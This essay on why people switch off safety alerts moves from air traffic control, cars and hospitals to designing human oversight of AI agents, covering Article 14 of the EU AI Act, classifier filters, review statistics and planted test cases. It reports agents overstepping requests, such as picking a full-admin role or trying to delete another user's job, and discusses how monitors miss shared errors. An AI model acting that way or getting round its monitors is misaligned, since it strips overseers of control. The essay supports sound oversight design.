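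Controllers often redirected the aircraft before the alert came. They were already watching the traffic the software monitored, so they could confirm or dismiss an alert at a glance. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. An unanswered alert is therefore weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

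The Wickens result may not hold for systems with much higher rates of false alerts. More than half of the alerts behind that result were real, a higher share than for any system in the table. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months and classed 313 as false. The same paper suggests that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound. That is plausible, but two real conflicts are too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond. Evidence from public warnings gives some reason for concern. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at prompting action over time.

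The laboratory and field results are consistent if the ability to check an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. A controller can check by looking at the radar and a driver by looking at the car ahead, but a nurse down the corridor may have to walk to the bedside. A user prompted to approve an unfamiliar script may have no practical way to check it. This would also explain why Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, before repeated prompts could have tired them.

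### Explanations that fit only some cases

**Irritating delivery** makes an unwelcome warning worse but doesn't seem decisive. Drivers accept vibration more readily than beeps, and visual speed warnings more readily than audible ones. But most Equinox drivers kept the collision alerts on, even though each imminent-collision alert had eight beeps and each lane alert had three. Drug alerts and permission prompts annoy people even when they are silent.

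Speed warnings are the only case explained mainly by disagreement with the rule, since many drivers exceed the limit on purpose. Some doctors disagree with a particular drug alert because they plan to monitor the patient, but they still want to avoid harm. The same goes for nurses and monitor alarms. More accurate warnings should therefore help much more in hospitals than with deliberate speeders.

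There is less evidence that people turn against a safeguard after **one bad failure**. Phantom braking could plausibly have that effect, and Volkswagen's data include a few dozen drivers who kept turning automatic braking off. But the share of Equinox trips with lane warning off rose gradually over about the first 10,000 miles, which looks like accumulated annoyance. In AAMI's Australian survey, only 13% of those who had turned a feature down or off said they didn't trust it. The Sukhoi captain at Mount Salak distrusted his terrain warning, but investigators reported no earlier false warning to explain this.

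Workload matters most when people have to respond to a warning while doing something else. Nurses with one patient responded faster than nurses with several, and the experiments by Manzey and colleagues also support this. Workload explains little about lane warning, which drivers can turn off when they aren't busy and then leave off for months. Uber's test operator had almost the opposite problem, since most of her job was waiting for a car to make a mistake.

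Switches and defaults affect how many people go without a safeguard, but not which safeguards they dislike. The two General Motors warnings had the same default and saved the driver's setting in the same way, yet drivers treated them very differently.

Default settings can also create the nuisance that leads people to ignore a safeguard. Drew and colleagues report that the San Francisco hospital had made its monitors more sensitive than the manufacturer recommended. It had lowered the limit for a fast heart rate from the factory setting of 150 beats per minute to 130, and had given a persistent irregular rhythm an audible alarm instead of a silent message. Under the factory settings, the patient who set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days would have stayed within the heart-rate limit, and the rhythm alarms would have been silent.

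The last explanation is that users bear the burden while other people get the benefit. This fits doctors and nurses, and it may fit speed warnings, but it fits the other car features badly. Automatic braking protects pedestrians and people in other vehicles, yet few drivers turn it off. Lane warning protects the driver, but it is among the least popular features. The split between burden and benefit seems to matter more when an organisation makes the decision. The FAA spared its controllers nuisance alerts at Guam, but the people on the aircraft bore the risk.

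Frequent warnings that need no response, especially ones that are hard to check, are the most general reason users switch off safety assistance. They account for much of the trouble with lane systems, drug alerts and monitors, and probably with permission prompts. The other factors mostly affect how quickly people lose patience and what they can do about it.

### How fewer false alarms can lead to over-reliance

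If useless warnings are the main problem, reducing them usually helps, but it can also make people less watchful. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes with computer aids. An operator who expects an alarm for every problem may fail to react when a problem occurs without one.

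Raising the warning threshold increases misses, but even a better sensor that misses no more than before can leave people less safe. Let $h$ be the share of hazards the system detects, $c$ the share of real warnings the person heeds, and $u$ the share of missed hazards the person notices unaided. The share of hazards that get past both is

$$h(1-c) + (1-h)(1-u)$$

Suppose a safety system detects 90% of hazards, and a new sensor removes most of its false alarms without changing the detection rate. People heed more warnings, but they also stop looking for hazards themselves.

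| Illustrative case | Real warnings heeded | Missed hazards noticed | Hazards that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who ignore many warnings | 70% | 60% | 31% |
| The same users with fewer false alarms | 95% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Users who already heed nearly all real warnings | 98% | 60% | 5.8% |
| The same users with fewer false alarms | 99% | 20% | 8.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the risk in cutting false alarms. Doing so helps a lot if people were ignoring real warnings. If they were already heeding them, as the controllers seem to have been, it helps little and may make them less vigilant. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the conflict-alert software did not need substantial changes.

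In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid was prone to false alarms kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent. They didn't need to, because that aid never missed a failure, but the same habit could save someone when a real system misses a hazard. Students whose aid often missed failures caught about 95% of the ones it missed, but they knew in advance that it would miss some. People who use a system that almost never misses have nothing to remind them that it can.

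One simulator study that Song and Wolfe review seems to show this protective effect. Drivers whose collision warning was oversensitive had learned to ignore it, so they were less affected when it missed a critical event.

Evidence from real roads is mixed. Song and Wolfe also cite a study in which drivers with forward collision warning reacted faster but tended to follow the car ahead more closely. Flannagan and colleagues found no substantial sign that drivers adapted in harmful ways over a year. Drivers who began with unusually short or long following distances moved toward the average, which the researchers attributed to getting used to a new car. The clearest cases of over-reliance involve automation that performs most of the task, as on the *Royal Majesty* and in Uber's test car, leaving the person little to do until it fails.

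### Where switching off was reasonable

Lane warning is the hardest case to judge. FenderBender's *Univ. of Michigan Analyzes GM's ADAS* reports that it reduced relevant crashes in General Motors cars by 10%, compared with 46% for automatic braking. If only half the drivers had lane warning on, it would have prevented 20% of relevant crashes for them. Suppose also that a car without it would have such a crash once in 1.5 million miles. Lane warning would then prevent one crash in 7.5 million miles, after about 2.8 million alerts. If each alert takes a second of attention, drivers spend about 780 hours, or nearly 20 working weeks, on alerts for each crash prevented.

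Many of those crashes would be minor, but some would kill people. The calculation also leaves out how irritating the warning is, and its result depends on its assumptions. A careful driver who often has to cross lines on narrow roads could reasonably turn the warning off, while a tired commuter on a motorway probably should not.

Other decisions are easier to defend. Doctors were right to dismiss most allergy alerts for drugs that their patients had already tolerated. A hospital can safely silence an alarm if another alarm covers the same problem. A driver has good reason to turn off automatic braking while an attached snowplough confuses the sensors. In each case the person had information the system lacked, or another protection remained in place.

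Clinicians in the outpatient study were usually wrong to override kidney alerts, and the pilots at Mount Salak were wrong to dismiss the terrain warning, since climbing would have had little downside. The FAA at Guam and programmers who wrote broad allow-rules were dealing with a real nuisance, but they removed nearly all of the protection when a narrower change would probably have worked.

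## Designing human oversight of AI systems

Lane warnings and drug alerts are automated checks on people. In human oversight of AI, a person checks a machine that may work faster than anyone can read and may have more knowledge of the task. If that person approves an action without reading it, often nobody has reviewed it.

A person who overrides an AI's decision is also using the safeguard as intended, unlike a doctor who sets a safeguard aside by overriding a drug alert. Either override may be mistaken. But a designer of AI oversight should worry if there are no overrides, even though a designer of drug alerts wants fewer of them.

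Most of the practical lessons still apply when people check machines instead of machines warning people. Dangerous actions are rare, so a reviewer who must approve everything sees almost only safe requests. Frequent requests wear people down, and people do much better when requests are easy to check. Broad exemptions remove far more protection than the nuisance justifies. Once software selects which AI actions a person should see, a machine is again warning a person, so everything known about false alarms applies to its flags.

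The lesson about trusting the user's own knowledge applies less well to AI agents. Drivers and doctors were often right to dismiss a warning because they knew something the machine didn't. A person approving an agent's actions may know less than the agent about the code, but more about who owns the files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

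### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these categories.

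The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. The company that supplies the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
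- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present.

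These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation postponed them six days before that date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has already published a guideline on implementing the article.

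A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human approver, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The classification depends on what a system is for, and human involvement doesn't change that.

The weakest item on the list is probably awareness of automation bias, because knowing about a bias may not stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. As a share of errors, this figure doesn't show whether the AI helped overall, but it suggests that competent people with full power to override an AI often don't do so when they should.

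### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these three approaches.

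A token human approver is enough to avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Letting people override an algorithm does little better, because they are bad at telling when it is wrong. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode risk scores, but typically made worse decisions when they did, such as detaining defendants the tool had recommended releasing. Explanations and training don't reliably make human input meaningful either, since explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training.

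Green's second criticism is that oversight rules legitimise systems that people cannot check. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consult the program in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the program was good enough.

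The person who approves a system's output can also be blamed for its errors. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the technology's vendors blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Recent cases outside government fit Green's account. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a US lawsuit in which a lawyer filed citations of non-existent cases without catching the error, and the trial court then relied on them in an order. It also cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At those rates, a doctor who reads 20 summaries a day would see invented content about three times every two working weeks and an omission on about half of working days, but nearly every summary would be fine.

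Green's argument is strongest where the overseer has no independent way to know the right answer, as when a judge cannot check a prediction about the next two years. It is weaker where the overseer has facts that the machine lacks. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also warns that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. It is therefore too sweeping to say that people cannot oversee algorithms, but Green's proposal depends only on the weaker claim that, for most systems in use, nobody has shown that the assigned people can oversee them.

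He would keep human oversight but make the institution justify it. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to explain why the algorithm suits the decision and test whether people can catch its errors, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. This process would be slow, and impractical for software that changes every few weeks, but its main requirement, testing overseers before relying on them, applies to almost any system.

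### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

The simplest way to protect a reviewer's attention is to stop asking about things that don't matter. In the General Motors cars, most drivers left on the warning that came about twice a week, and many switched off the one that came ten times a day. A coding agent can make ordinary edits without approval and ask only before deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and changes to live systems.

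Someone still has to recognise which actions those are. Sometimes the command makes it obvious. At Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. A rule that sends every grant of administrator rights to a person for approval would catch that. In another case there, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job is routine if it belongs to the user, but the command doesn't show whose job it is.

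Designers can avoid part of this problem by making more actions reversible instead of changing the questions. If "delete" moves files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, and outgoing email waits ten minutes before it is sent, a wrong guess about the stakes does less damage. But an undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and nothing can recall a leaked password.

### Reviewing plans

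A plan lets the reviewer make one decision about a whole task, and Claude Code users seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts.

An agent learns things as it works, and its actions after a user approves its plan may go well beyond that plan. The approval can then do harm by looking like permission for these actions too. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes let a dangerous action through because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

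A plan is more useful if it also sets limits by saying what the agent will change, what it will leave alone and when it will stop to ask. Software can then compare each later action with the plan. Tests of coding agents by Yang, Zhou and colleagues support this, since automated reviewers approved far fewer forbidden actions when the request stated the limits.

Users should probably write down their limits for an agent before they see its plan. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Someone who has just typed "only my own files" is more likely to notice that a plan covers the whole folder. Those experiments were about predictions, so the benefit may not carry over to agents' plans. Many users will also want to skip writing limits because it takes effort.

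### From 10,000 actions to 109

Automatic filtering can shorten a reviewer's list far more than either of those changes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A filter catches 89% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's classifier did in its experiment with 1,053 testers, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of the safe ones. On average, the reviewer then sees about 109 actions instead of 10,000, and about 8% of them are dangerous instead of 0.1%. At ten seconds per action, the review takes 18 minutes instead of 28 hours.

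The assumed 1% matters a great deal:

| Safe actions wrongly flagged | Items the reviewer sees | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 49 | 18% |
| 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 5% | 508 | 1.8% |
| 8.5% | 858 | 1.0% |

The top and bottom rates are the ones Anthropic measured for its full classifier and for the fast first stage alone. The table holds the catch rate at 89%, but in practice it rises and falls with these rates. The full classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions, and the fast stage missed 6.6%. At those miss rates, choosing the full classifier would spare the reviewer about 810 items and let through roughly one more dangerous action.

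A shorter list doesn't help if the reviewer still approves nearly everything. A reviewer who saw all 10,000 actions and blocked 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers, would stop 1.4 of the 10 dangerous actions. If the same reviewer saw only the flagged actions and still blocked 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would stop 1.2, because the filter had missed one. The reviewer would have to block at least 15.3% of the dangerous actions on the short list to stop as many as with the full list. Blocking 60%, about the rate in Yan's experiment with plain-language prompts, would stop 5.3, and blocking 90% would stop 8.

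There is reason to expect some improvement, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. But 8% is still rare by the standards of this research. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when targets appear in 10% of cases or fewer. People could review the short list carefully, but that doesn't mean they are likely to.

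A designer can reduce the dependence on the reviewer by keeping every flagged action blocked until someone releases it. If the reviewer is inattentive and does nothing, the dangerous actions stay blocked. However, 100 safe actions are also held up until the agent finds another route or a person steps in, and a reviewer who tires of this may start releasing everything.

### Checking what the filter let through

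In the example, the 9,891 unflagged actions include about one dangerous action (1.1 on average). Someone should review a sample of them afterwards, but this is unlikely to catch a particular mistake, and the damage may already be done. A random 5% sample adds about 495 items to the reviewer's 109 and has only a 5% chance of including any given missed action.

Sampling unflagged actions can measure how often the filter misses dangerous ones, but even that takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 9,000 unflagged actions is dangerous, reviewers would have to examine about 27,000 of them without finding a dangerous one. It makes more sense to sample heavily from the kinds of action that could do the most harm and from those the filter nearly flagged.

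*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the US food-assistance programme, supports adding ordinary review of unflagged cases. When staff reviewed only the AI's flags, reducing the share of detectable errors it flagged from 100% to 60% cut the number of jurisdictions that met the target from 21 to 17. When staff also carried out ordinary review of unflagged cases, the number fell only from 27 to 25. The combined system was more exposed to human mistakes on flagged cases because nobody checked those cases twice. The sample for ordinary review should therefore include a few flagged cases that a reviewer has released.

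The person who does the sampling need not be the one who handles the flags. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which studies results in aggregate and retrains or redesigns the system. Sampling is part of systemic oversight, and an organisation that employs only approvers may have nobody to do it.

### Shared errors and trust in the filter

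One objection to using a filter is that someone then has to check the filter. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that having AI do the checking does not remove the limits of human review, because someone must then establish that the AI's judgement was correct.

The agent and the filter may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's classifier runs on one of the company's own Claude models and reviews the actions of another. Hiding the agent's explanations from the filter prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help when both models miss the same problem.

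*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives an idea of how much AI reviewers overlap in the errors they miss. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, so using several different models would seem to help considerably. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when results are pooled. If three filters each wrongly flagged a different 1% of safe actions, the reviewer in the example would see about 310 items, of which 3% were dangerous.

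All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An agent can make the same kind of error by failing to back up a database before changing it. A filter that checks actions one at a time has nothing to check when the agent skips the backup. A fixed rule works better, such as refusing any deletion until the software finds a recent backup.

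Over-reliance is harder to fix. A reviewer who sees only flagged items may start to assume that everything else is safe. They also get less practice at the underlying work, and Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. In the example, 11 out of 12 flags are false, so the reviewer also has reason to doubt each flag. Showing the reviewer each action before the filter's verdict might help, and so might mixing some unflagged actions into the list.

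The objection that a filter needs checking is correct, but without a filter a person would have to handle 10,000 requests, and Anthropic's testers did badly long before they reached that number. A filter that someone regularly tests is very likely better. The overseen system must not be able to change its own monitoring, so Anthropic's default rules block an agent from disabling logs or editing its own permissions.

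### Making "off" temporary, narrow and logged

People sometimes have good reason to turn the checks off. A programmer who runs an agent on a throwaway copy of a database doesn't need to approve each deletion. The exemption should cover only that database and should end automatically when the task does, as when automatic braking turns back on the next time the car starts.

Claude Code already does something like this with users' own allow-rules. In auto mode, it ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous patterns will always be incomplete.

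Users can end up renewing an exemption every day out of habit, as drivers can with speed warnings, and the log can reveal this. Ten identical renewals suggest that the prompt is unnecessary, and someone should replace the exemption with a narrow permanent rule. The log could also become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious organisation may be tempted not to keep one.

Green mentions policies that require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm. These policies may prevent bad overrides, but they also make disagreeing with the algorithm more work than agreeing with it, and tired staff will tend to agree. If the purpose is to keep a working human check, designers should instead require written reasons and approval for switching that check off.

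### Where hard stops belong

A hard stop is suitable when the action it blocks is almost never right, the harm would be serious, and anyone with a legitimate exception can get through quickly. The hospital trial did not meet the last condition, and it ended early because four patients went without needed treatment.

Anthropic uses hard stops mainly against leaks. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, even if the user asks for it, and administrators can add other prohibitions. Someone who needs to send the data can run the command themselves or leave auto mode. Leaving auto mode also removes the check on everything else the agent does until the user switches back, so a one-time exception for a single command would be safer.

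Under Article 14, an organisation that uses a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition, to identify someone may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It is important that they do this separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce missed rare targets by having two people search together, which did not help. The law allows exceptions where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

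### Testing overseers with planted cases

Having a human approver does very little to show that oversight works, and the approval rate doesn't show much more. Overseers can be tested directly by giving them cases with known answers and counting how many problems they catch. Airports have done this for years because dangerous items are so rare in real luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in both baggage checks and cancer screening at well below 1%.

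*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets feedback, and the system records the share of planted threats that each screener detects. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the planted threats.

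Planted cases have to look real, or the reviewer learns to spot the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. A planted command should be easier to disguise than a planted gun because it is only text, but it still has to suit the agent's task.

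It is doubtful that planted cases make people more vigilant. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews experiments that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. But planted cases are worth having even if they only measure performance, because without them an organisation may not learn that its reviewers miss most dangerous actions until one of those actions does serious damage.

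Planted items work well with a filter. Adding 10 to the 109 items in the example would raise the share that should be refused from 8% to 16%. Adding 10 to the unfiltered 10,000 would raise it from 0.1% to 0.2%, which nobody would notice. Planting some items before the filter would test the filter and the reviewer together.

Ten cases are too few to judge one person, however. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true rate from about 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, so most organisations would have to combine results across a team or over many months. They should also count how many safe actions reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

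Planted cases could also help regulators. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. A checklist can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training, but a company could pass even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments can show whether overseers detect errors, but they require expert staff, and the company may have to repeat them whenever the system or the people change. Langer and colleagues want a practical method between the two. Routine planted cases could be part of it, because they produce results continuously during normal work.

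Some of the harms that Article 14 is meant to prevent are difficult to plant as tests of an overseer. An auditor can insert a command to delete a live database, and everyone will agree that the overseer should block it. An unfair hiring recommendation is harder to use as a test, because several definitions of fairness exist and no system can satisfy them all at once. An overseer who lets the recommendation through may be inattentive, or may be applying a different definition from the auditor's.
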